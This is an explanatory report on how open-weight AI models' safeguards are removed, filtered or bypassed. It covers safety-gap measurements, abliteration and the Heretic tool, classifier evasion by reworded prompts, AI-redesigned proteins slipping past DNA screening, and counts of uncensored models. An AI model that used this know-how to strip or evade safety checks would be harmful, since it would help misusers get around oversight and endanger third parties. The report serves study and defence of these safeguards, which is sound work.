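Most derivatives of R1 did not start from a repaired version. The download page for R1 1776 lists it as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1 and shows only 11 fine-tuned versions of R1 1776 itself. Developers who began before February 2025 had no repaired version to start from, and some later developers may not have cared about political topics.

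### How much a safeguard conceals

Deliberate removal of safeguards is a harder test than accidental damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software for measuring what a model can do after its safeguards are removed. They tried it on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

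They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers. One is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that people with dangerous knowledge would also tend to have. The other is the share of openly dangerous requests with which the model complies. The safety gap is the difference between this product after the safeguards are gone and before:

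safety gap = (accuracy × compliance) after removal − (accuracy × compliance) before removal

The Llama models usually complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biological requests as released, and with up to 95% after their safeguards were removed. Their accuracy hardly changed. The safeguards had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge behind them. For example, a model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%.

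The gap was wider in larger models. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, but the intact models' scores stayed roughly constant because most of them refused nearly everything. A developer who tests only the intact model could therefore conclude that a more capable release is no more dangerous than the last. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models against this kind of tampering, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so before release.

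Removal took relatively little computing at every size. Some methods lowered the model's accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which would be a real drawback for an attacker. Another method left the quality of its answers almost unchanged.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a rough measure of danger, because accuracy was measured on benign questions. A model that answers those well may still do badly on dangerous ones, and the product would then be too high. The models also had only ordinary safety training, so the experiment shows how weak that is but does not test special protections against tampering.

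### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training only hides what a model knows, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing material related to biological threats from the training text, then training several models of identical design on it from scratch.

Their filter worked in two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. It immediately accepted documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could review the rest and keep the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

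The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training text. A looser version applied the classifier in the last phase of training, which uses more specialised material, and removed about 5% of that phase's documents instead of 9%. Both versions erred on the side of removing too much.

A model can beat chance on the biology part of the WMDP test without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on general knowledge, common sense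 or reading comprehension.

The filtered models also resisted tampering better than models protected by any of the earlier methods that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. Filtering was also the only protection in the experiment that a well-meaning user would not remove by accident. Harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

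One of filtering's four important limits is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. On a set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped attackers who both trained the model further and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the documents may gain little from the model. This is more reassuring for information that is easy to look up than for information that takes expertise to interpret.

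The second limit is that filtering has not worked reliably for tendencies such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any part of the training text. It seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of that text. Casper and colleagues add that computer security is a difficult case, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it.

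Third, O'Brien and colleagues used small models that they did not train to compete with the best of their size, and they tested proxy knowledge rather than real dangerous tasks. Larger models might reconstruct missing knowledge from what remains. Casper and colleagues also cite OpenAI researchers who found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

The last limit is that filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot correct a model already in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the last phase of training. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped the models guess. A closed developer can use filtering more flexibly, since it could withhold the filtered knowledge from the model and let only trusted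 customers connect the model to a database that contains it.

### Outside tests of tamper resistance

Many research groups have tried to make safeguards harder to remove after a model has learned dangerous material. They often report that, in their own tests, a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues examined attacks by other researchers on the same kinds of defenses. The best defenses they knew of withstood only several hundred training steps. Defenses that survived longer attacks tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

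| Protection | How it fared | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% to as much as 95%, with little computing | Dombrowski and colleagues, on other developers' models |
| "Unlearning" of dangerous knowledge after training | Reversed with fewer than 100 examples | Studies reviewed by Bengio and colleagues |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Held for several hundred steps at best | Outside researchers, reviewed by Casper and colleagues |
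| Filtering the original training data | Held for up to 10,000 steps | O'Brien and colleagues, on their own models |

The second row comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that technical protections for open-weight models remain immature. The rows do not use a common measure. One training step can process several examples at once (16 passages in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues), and an attacker can reuse the same hundred examples many times. The filtering result comes from the defense's developers, who tried to make their attacks as strong as possible, but outside attackers have broken other defenses that looked strong in their developers' tests.

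Small details of an attack can change whether it succeeds, and a safeguard that survives one form of tampering may fail against another. Casper and colleagues report that no study has yet thoroughly compared all the main types of defense, and that no testing framework covers the full range of attacks. A developer's claim that a model is tamper-resistant therefore applies only to the attacks tested.

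Even a 10,000-step attack costs little. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues each took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour, though a larger model would cost more. They think suitable training data may be the greater obstacle, since the test questions and documents they used had cost their creators more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

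A protection that costs $10,000 to remove may stop most individuals from removing it themselves, and it gives society more time to prepare. But it gives no lasting protection once someone shares a working copy without it, because later users can use that copy without paying for the removal. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already shared such copies of thousands of text models.

The patches for R1 show that outsiders can change a very large model's behaviour within weeks or months, without the developer's help and usually without serious damage to its reasoning. A company that wants the corrected behaviour can get it by choosing a patch whose aims match its own, keeping up with new releases and repeating the tests after any further training. This is much more work than a customer of a closed model has to do.

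## Tests of filters around and beyond the model

A downstream filter can reduce the harm from a faulty model without anyone changing its weights. How easily a misuser can avoid the filter depends mostly on where it is installed and who runs it.

### Three places for a filter

| Place | Who runs the filter | Can a misuser switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an application | The company or person who built the application | Yes, if they run their own copy of the model; a customer of someone else's application has to trick the filter or leave |
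| At a host or model hub | The company that runs models for customers or stores them for download | No, but they can run a copy from elsewhere |
| At an external bottleneck | A DNA supplier, email provider or bank | No, but they can look for a provider that doesn't check, or for another route |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that external safeguards released with a model "can be trivially disabled". It says they are still useful for preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse and giving developers something to build into their products.

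A hub such as Hugging Face has less power over misuse than a company that runs models on its own servers, because it mostly stores files and cannot see what people ask a model after they download it. It can set terms of use, ask people to identify themselves before downloading, scan uploads and remove a model. A scan can find malicious code hidden in a file, but the hub would have to run the model and test it to learn whether it will help with a crime. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, so it could hardly test them all thoroughly.

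A hub that removes a model also has to recognise it when someone uploads it again under another name. The UK AI Security Institute describes ways to do this by tracing a model's ancestry or marking its weights. People can defeat these methods with some effort, and the institute thinks the main obstacle to using them is building them into the platforms. It expects that halting downloads would slow a model's spread but not recall existing copies. Removing the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 could likewise do no more than slow its spread.

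An external bottleneck is a point that a harmful act must pass through to reach the victim, such as the recipient's email filter. Email is only a partial bottleneck, because a fraudster can call or text instead.

### How a safety classifier works

The usual application filter is a safety classifier, a model that labels text as acceptable or not. The application first sends the classifier the user's request and a description of what is forbidden. If the classifier labels the request acceptable, the main model writes an answer, which the classifier can also check before the user sees it. The second check matters because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful answer.

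Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, pioneered using a fine-tuned language model to check both prompts and responses. Meta trained it on examples sorted into categories of harm. It is quick because it returns only a short verdict, but a deployer whose rules differ much from those categories may have to retrain it.

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers, by further training its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the deployer writes a policy in ordinary language and the classifier reasons from that policy before it labels the text. The deployer can read this reasoning to see why the classifier chose a label. A gaming forum and a medical service could use the same classifier with different rules, and either could change its rules without retraining the classifier. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety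 Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says that deployers can make such changes in hours rather than weeks. A company that learned of a new fault in its model could therefore add a rule against the resulting answers before anyone repaired the weights.

The classifiers' reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for developers who have too few examples to train their own classifier, and for cases where a good, explainable label matters more than speed. On OpenAI's own test with multiple policies, the larger version reached 46.3% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The result suggests a smaller open model can compete with a leading closed model of 2025 at this task, but it comes from the classifier's developer and does not measure how often the classifier detects harmful requests.

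### Tests by outsiders

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections and included many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Another 145 were new, and most of these presented a harmful request as business, research or another ordinary activity. The table shows five of the ten classifiers. The study did not test gpt-oss-safeguard.

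| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 49.9% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

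The classifier that was most accurate on the public prompts was 57 percentage points less accurate on the new ones. Its developers may have trained it on the public collections, directly or indirectly, or it may have learned to recognise openly harmful wording that the new prompts avoided. Young could not tell which. He suggests choosing classifiers by how little their accuracy drops, which would favour the older IBM model. But that model's lead over the newer one on the new prompts was smaller than the margin of error of about eight points, and it was far less accurate on the public ones. A small drop in accuracy does little for a deployer if the classifier was inaccurate to begin with.

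Some of the new prompts would also be hard for a person to judge. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. Either a fraudster or a real supplier might send this message. Part of the low score is therefore due to missing context that even a better classifier couldn't get from the text. Across all ten classifiers, 87% of the harmful requests framed as business got through.

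Two classifiers sometimes wrote the harmful material instead of classifying, Nvidia's in 13.6% of responses and the older of the two IBM models in 11.1%. Young regards this as more dangerous than an ordinary miss. That would be true in an application that displayed the classifier's text, but an application that only checked for a verdict would never show that text to the user. The test is reported in a preprint by one researcher, and some figures in the text do not match the tables, so small differences between classifiers deserve little weight. The test used single messages in English, and studies that Young cites found that classifiers do worse in other languages and that attacks spread over several messages can be highly effective.

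A newer version of Llama Guard did better in a different test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard 4's detection rate ranged from 49% to 100% across jailbreaks that did not depend on the model under attack. The researchers chose the harmless prompts and were comparing Llama Guard 4 with their own defense, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with Young's. In both tests, however, a single average hides large differences between kinds of attack.

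Even a filter with a good detection rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If a classifier catches 82% of harmful requests and each rewording has an independent chance of getting past it, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Rewordings of one request are probably not independent, so the true figure may be lower. A company that hosts the application can also notice repeated blocked requests from one account and suspend it. But if the company uses an open classifier, an attacker can download the same one and test rewordings in private until one works. Deployers can make this harder by keeping their policy secret or combining several filters.

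Outsiders can't easily count how many deployers use classifiers, because a company can download one without running it, or run one without announcing it. OpenAI and Microsoft encourage their use in the advice they give with their open-weight models. ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025, builds shared safety tools so that smaller platforms need not start from nothing. Maginative also reports that OpenAI uses the policy-reading approach internally and had spent up to 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning in recent launches. A small firm may decide it can't afford anything similar.

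### The burden of false alarms

Harmful requests are usually a small share of the total, so even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day, that one in 1,000 is harmful, and that its filter performs as Qwen3Guard did in Young's test.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
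| Blocked | 820 | 87,912 |
| Allowed | 180 | 911,088 |

The filter blocks 88,732 requests a day, of which fewer than 1% are harmful. If staff spent a minute checking each one, they would need almost 1,500 hours a day. If nobody checks, the service turns away nearly 88,000 legitimate requests and its customers start looking for a competitor with a looser filter. Some of the people turned away may be doing protective work, like the Hugging Face staff whose requests commercial models refused after the July break-in.

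A more permissive filter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At LlamaGuard-3-8B's rates, the service would wrongly block about 27,000 requests but catch only 218 of the 1,000 harmful ones, and still fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. If a filter could catch 82% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 45% of its alarms would be correct. Somebody will eventually turn off a filter that annoys customers, so for rare kinds of misuse, reducing false alarms can be as important to a deployer as catching more attacks.

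### Repairing DNA screening

Scientists often order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how some suppliers screen these orders. They compare each order with databases of known toxins and pathogens and review any close match further. They also check the customer's identity and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Someone with an uncorrected AI model and a harmful plan may still need to get past these checks.

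In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to test whether AI could defeat the screening software. The software looks for resemblance to known sequences, but AI design tools can change a protein's sequence so that it looks different and the protein may still work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. The design tools were open-source, so their developers could not have recalled copies already in use, and the practical place for a repair was the screening software.

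The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes an experiment published in *Science* in October 2025. Researchers used three open-source models to generate 76,080 sequences meant to imitate 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins. They then gave the sequences to four developers of screening software. The experiment took place entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins.

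The software generally recognised the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one product flagged only about 23% of them. Upgrades raised average detection to 72%, though other accounts, including *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026), give 97%. The lower figure appears to cover all the redesigned sequences, and the higher one only those that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The higher figure is more relevant to safety if the predictions are right, but about 3% of the most worrying designs still passed.

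The repair resembled a well-run software fix. Horvitz and Wittmann first worked privately with two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then brought in the makers of screening software and asked Microsoft's computer security staff how to handle an undisclosed flaw. They also alerted the suppliers' trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and government experts. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says the work took ten months and the team distributed the patch to DNA companies worldwide. The researchers published only afterwards, and a non-profit organisation decides who may see the sensitive data.

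This was possible partly because a few software developers serve many suppliers. The team could keep the flaw quiet while those developers worked, whereas Log4j's maintainers had to write their fix in public code used by a great many strangers. Ticong reports that most developers of the screening software issued upgrades. That is good uptake among developers, but it does not show how many suppliers installed the new versions, and it leaves out any supplier that never screened.

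### How far the patch can be trusted

The experiment did not show how dangerous the gap had been. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the study but said the team had not tested in the laboratory whether the designs would behave like the originals. Clara Schoeder of Leipzig University made a similar criticism in heise's *Study*, a German news report, and added that making such proteins still takes considerable expertise.

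Later work addresses part of this criticism. A laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce sequences that both keep their function and get past the updated software. This makes the patch look stronger and the original danger somewhat smaller. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) also tested the patched products under harder conditions, giving the software only parts of each redesigned sequence. They used 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison.

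Two of the four products performed well without further changes. Another missed many of the dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. These differences matter because a supplier can't tell from results on ordinary threats how well its software will detect redesigned ones. Wittmann and colleagues also expect sequence screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does, rather than checking what it resembles, would be the natural successor, but none was ready for use by July 2026. Nearly all of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, suppliers, screening companies or bodies that promote screening, so they know the products well but have reasons to want the repair to succeed.

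The false-alarm problem is extreme in DNA screening. Twist Bioscience told WBHM that it had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. Screening may have missed some malicious orders and deterred others, but nearly every alarm at such a company must involve a legitimate customer. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a "rule-out" test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is safe, and lists needless flags on harmless sequences among screening's weaknesses. In one study that Khan and Thorat cite, an average of 34% of results from a widely used search tool wrongly suggested a link to a pathogen or toxin.

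A supplier can tolerate more false alarms than a chat service can, because its customers already wait days for delivery and its staff can telephone a laboratory to ask what an order is for. But these checks cost money, and a company that screens carefully competes on price with companies that don't.

### The gap in coverage

Screening is largely voluntary, and its quality varies between companies and countries. Some suppliers don't screen at all, and some laboratories can buy benchtop machines to make their own DNA. Khan and Thorat warn that a malicious customer could choose a supplier in a country with weak enforcement. In mid-2026 the European Union was still working on legislation.

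Software is also only one part of the check. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, filled a test order for worrying material from a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Khan and Thorat note that the consortium said the system had worked as intended. The result still suggests that suppliers don't reliably find out who is ordering and why, and a software patch would not change that.

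Coverage matters more when malicious customers can choose where to order. Suppose DNA suppliers with 80% of the market screen every order, and their software catches 97% of dangerous ones. If a malicious customer picks a supplier at random in proportion to its sales, the chance of detection is about 78%. If the customer knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance is close to zero. Raising the detection rate from 97% to 99% would help very little in either case, but getting the remaining suppliers to screen orders would help a great deal. This is the weakest-link problem again, but there are far fewer DNA suppliers than copies of a popular model, and they are registered businesses that a government can inspect.

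### Which harms filters can reduce

Filters inside an application are most useful against user-side harm. A company whose model gives dangerous medical advice wants to stop it, and a filter may be the quickest way while someone works on a lasting repair. But the company has to be able to describe the fault. CrowdStrike found that political subjects made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. A safety classifier would have been poorly suited to catching this, because neither the request nor the code looks harmful. A program that scans code for weaknesses would have had a better chance.

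Careless operators benefit most from filters that somebody else runs. A small firm that rents an open-weight model from a host may receive updated filtering without doing anything. If the firm ran a downloaded copy instead, it would have to install a filter, pay for it and keep it up to date.

An application filter protects third parties only while the misuser relies on a service that has one. Once they leave, only external bottlenecks can help, and how much they help depends on the crime. DNA screening can stop a dangerous order if the supplier takes part. But someone who makes sexual images of a real person on a home computer needs no supplier, so a platform can intervene only when they try to share the images, after the images have been made.

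## What counts of published derivatives show

How much the gaps in these filters matter depends on whether people publish models without safeguards, how soon they publish them, and how many others use them. Most of the evidence comes from the model hub Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported that the hub had more than 300,000 model pages in August 2023 and called it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Two years later, the hub had about six times as many pages.

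### How models change from one maker to the next

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the model they started from, and the paper uses these entries to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. IBM's original model had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

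About 15% of the 320,065 derivatives paired with a parent model had a different licence from the parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids uses such as sexually explicit content and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When makers of derivatives changed this licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two software licences with no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues note that such a change might break the original terms. The licence is one of the few means of control a developer keeps after release, and the maker of a derivative can leave out its conditions.

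Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. A parent's description page was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had pages whose wording showed that software had generated at least part of the text. A small firm choosing a derivative would look on that page for warnings and test results. But licences and descriptions are only what the uploader wrote, so a model with a poor page may still be as safe as its parent.

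*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads had shifted from models with unrestricted licences towards models with acceptable-use rules. It also found that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads, models with further general training 16%, and compressed models 4%. At least 7% went to derivatives of other derivatives. A correction to the original model would reach users of those models only if every developer in the chain adopted it.

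### Counting models without safeguards

People who remove a model's safeguards usually say so, because they want others to find the model. Common labels are "uncensored" and "abliterated". The second refers to a method that finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

A widely repeated figure of about 7,000 such models comes from a talk by Casper (2025), *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. A summary published with the talk attributes the number to his research. In the talk, Casper said that typing "uncensored" or "abliterated" into Hugging Face's search box would quickly bring up some 7,000 models. This is reasonable evidence that such models are easy to find, but nobody had checked the results for duplicates or mislabelled entries.

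Other counts took more work. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for a longer list of keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, used software that learned from a small set of known examples to find others. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) combined keyword searches with complete listings of 15 prolific accounts, then had GPT-5 sort the results. Michigan Public's news report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives the number of models that Hugging Face itself listed as abliterated.

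| Source | Date of count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 (published) | Over 11,000 | Models that the software judged to be uncensored |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models with a matching keyword, including "roleplay" |
| Casper | November 2025 | About 7,000 | Anything the search box returned for two words |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, by GPT-5's judgement |
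| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |

These numbers do not form a trend, because each source counted something different. Sokhansanj's keywords would include models made for interactive fiction that may still refuse dangerous requests. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its search results as false matches, which suggests that simple searches overcount, but GPT-5 made those decisions and no person checked them. All the counts also miss models with innocent-sounding names, and most miss copies on other sites.

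Counting pages also overstates the variety of models without safeguards. More than two-thirds of those that 10a Labs found were compressed copies of others. The number of originals, about 3,500, is the better estimate of how often someone has removed a model's safeguards and published the result. Sokhansanj's larger total was only about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face.

The labels seem to be accurate. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary ones. GPT-5 graded the answers, and Sokhansanj judged a sample of 300 himself. The two agreed in 99.7% of cases on whether the model had complied. He chose the 20 models to cover the main families and favoured large, recent ones, so the 80% may not hold for other modified models. A model can also comply with a request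 but give an incorrect or useless answer.

### How soon they appear

Until late 2025, removing safeguards took some knowledge of a model's internals. A free program called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original models without safeguards per month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. One account used the program on 72 families of models in 79 days.

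The change also shows that a trend can quickly become outdated. Sokhansanj's data, which end in September 2025, showed growth slowing. He suggested that companies were releasing fewer notable new models to modify. Two months later, Heretic accounted for more than half of that month's new originals.

None of these studies measured the usual delay between a model's release and the first version without safeguards. Sokhansanj observed that surges tended to follow major releases. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since August 2025, and modified versions of GLM-5.3, a 2026 Chinese model, also appeared soon after its release. Since Heretic can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, the delay now probably depends mostly on how many people want such a version. If a developer finds a serious fault a week after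 release, modified copies probably already exist.

### How much people use them

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the models in his collection, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top five of 1,303 accounts had 60.6% of the collection's downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download the models, and a company that starts a fresh cloud machine every morning may download the same model each time. But someone who downloads a model once may use it for years, or copy it to a friend's computer without adding to the count. Hugging Face also gave no download figures for almost a tenth of the models. The 43.1 million downloads therefore show substantial demand, but they could have come from a few hundred thousand people or several million.

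Ordinary users of hosted models seldom encounter versions without safeguards. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many hosts. There are exceptions, such as Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models and commissioned one of its own. Other people then compressed and republished that model 73 times.

10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended one of these models. General chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud and malware but also any content that specifically exploited the missing safeguards. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. The projects averaged about seven stars each, so most seem to have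 been obscure.

The number of new applications began rising sharply in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powered 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama's library offered it. If this explanation is right, one derivative that a popular program makes easy to install would matter more than another thousand obscure ones.

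Compression also makes models easier to run, but it is unclear how many people choose compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed versions made up 47.5% of the uncensored models but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure is probably too low, because a single account, mradermacher, had 21.5% of all the downloads, and 10a Labs lists it as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred each model's format from its labels and treated models without a clear label as uncompressed.

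### Scans of exposed servers

Researchers can also get a partial view of models in use by scanning the internet for Ollama. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but operators can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and some do so without realising it when they follow common installation instructions. Ollama has no built-in password, so anyone who finds an exposed machine can list the models on it.

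In *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelLABS reports a 293-day scan run with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. The scan found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. The Hacker News's January coverage (2026) put China's share at just over 30%. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that an earlier scan of 15 programs similar to Ollama found 320,102 exposed services.

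The totals overstate how many machines are exposed at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the machines in its data only once, while 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans over a year from February 2025, which found 152,137 internet addresses in total but only about 13,250 on an average day. The daily number still grew by 53% over the year.

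| What SentinelLABS found | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| Could call other software, for instance to run code or fetch data | Over 48% |
| Could process images | 22% |
| Used one particular compressed format | 48% |
| Carried a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards | At least 201 machines, or about 0.1% |

The last figure is a minimum, because SentinelLABS could see only the instructions that machines exposed. It also does not include every machine running an abliterated model, which needs no special instruction. But the most common models by far were ordinary ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The typical operator in these scans seems careless about security and uninterested in removing safeguards.

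Careless operators can still endanger other people. A criminal can send requests to a model on an exposed machine and leave the owner to pay for the electricity. If the model can run code or read files, a stranger may be able to use it to reach the owner's data. The criminal needs no hardware or account, so a developer or host has no account to suspend.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether operators installed security updates to Ollama itself. For each of five known vulnerabilities, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones for Heartbleed, because half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, which left little time to see an upgrade, and an operator who updated while moving to a new address would count as having left. The overall mix of versions improved, mainly because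 new machines arrived with newer software. Since Ollama's developers can't install updates on these machines, fixes seem to spread largely as operators replace old installations.

A scan can't show who is using a model, what they ask or whether anyone comes to harm. It also misses every machine that is not open to the internet, including most home computers and probably most machines run by people who want to hide what they are doing. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the machines it found, so warning all the owners would be difficult. Xu and colleagues found that cloud and hosting companies ran the five networks with the most exposure. Those companies could contact their customers, as hosting companies did when they updated their machines after Heartbleed.

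### Stable Diffusion and the deepfake variants

Image models have a longer history of misuse than text models, and more of the harm is documented. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images with captions. They identified 3,226 links that they suspected led to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took the list offline. In August 2024 LAION published a version without 2,236 suspect links.

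Cleaning the list could not change models already trained on it, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator released in 2022. The Stanford researchers recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safeguards. The original page stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until Runway, the company that had published it, removed it at the end of August 2024 without publicly explaining why.

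Copies were already on many computers, and another account soon offered the same model on Hugging Face, labelled as a mirror of the withdrawn page. Programs that fetched the model automatically from the old address stopped working until somebody changed the address. The withdrawal briefly inconvenienced lawful users, and people who already had a copy could ignore it. The derivatives also remained available, and offenders mainly use modified models. Casper, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, attributes this to the models running offline on offenders' own devices, where others have little chance to moderate or detect the output.

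In a 2025 study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable image model variants built to depict particular people. These variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them depicted women, from celebrities to people with small Instagram followings. Many were adapters, which someone could make from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

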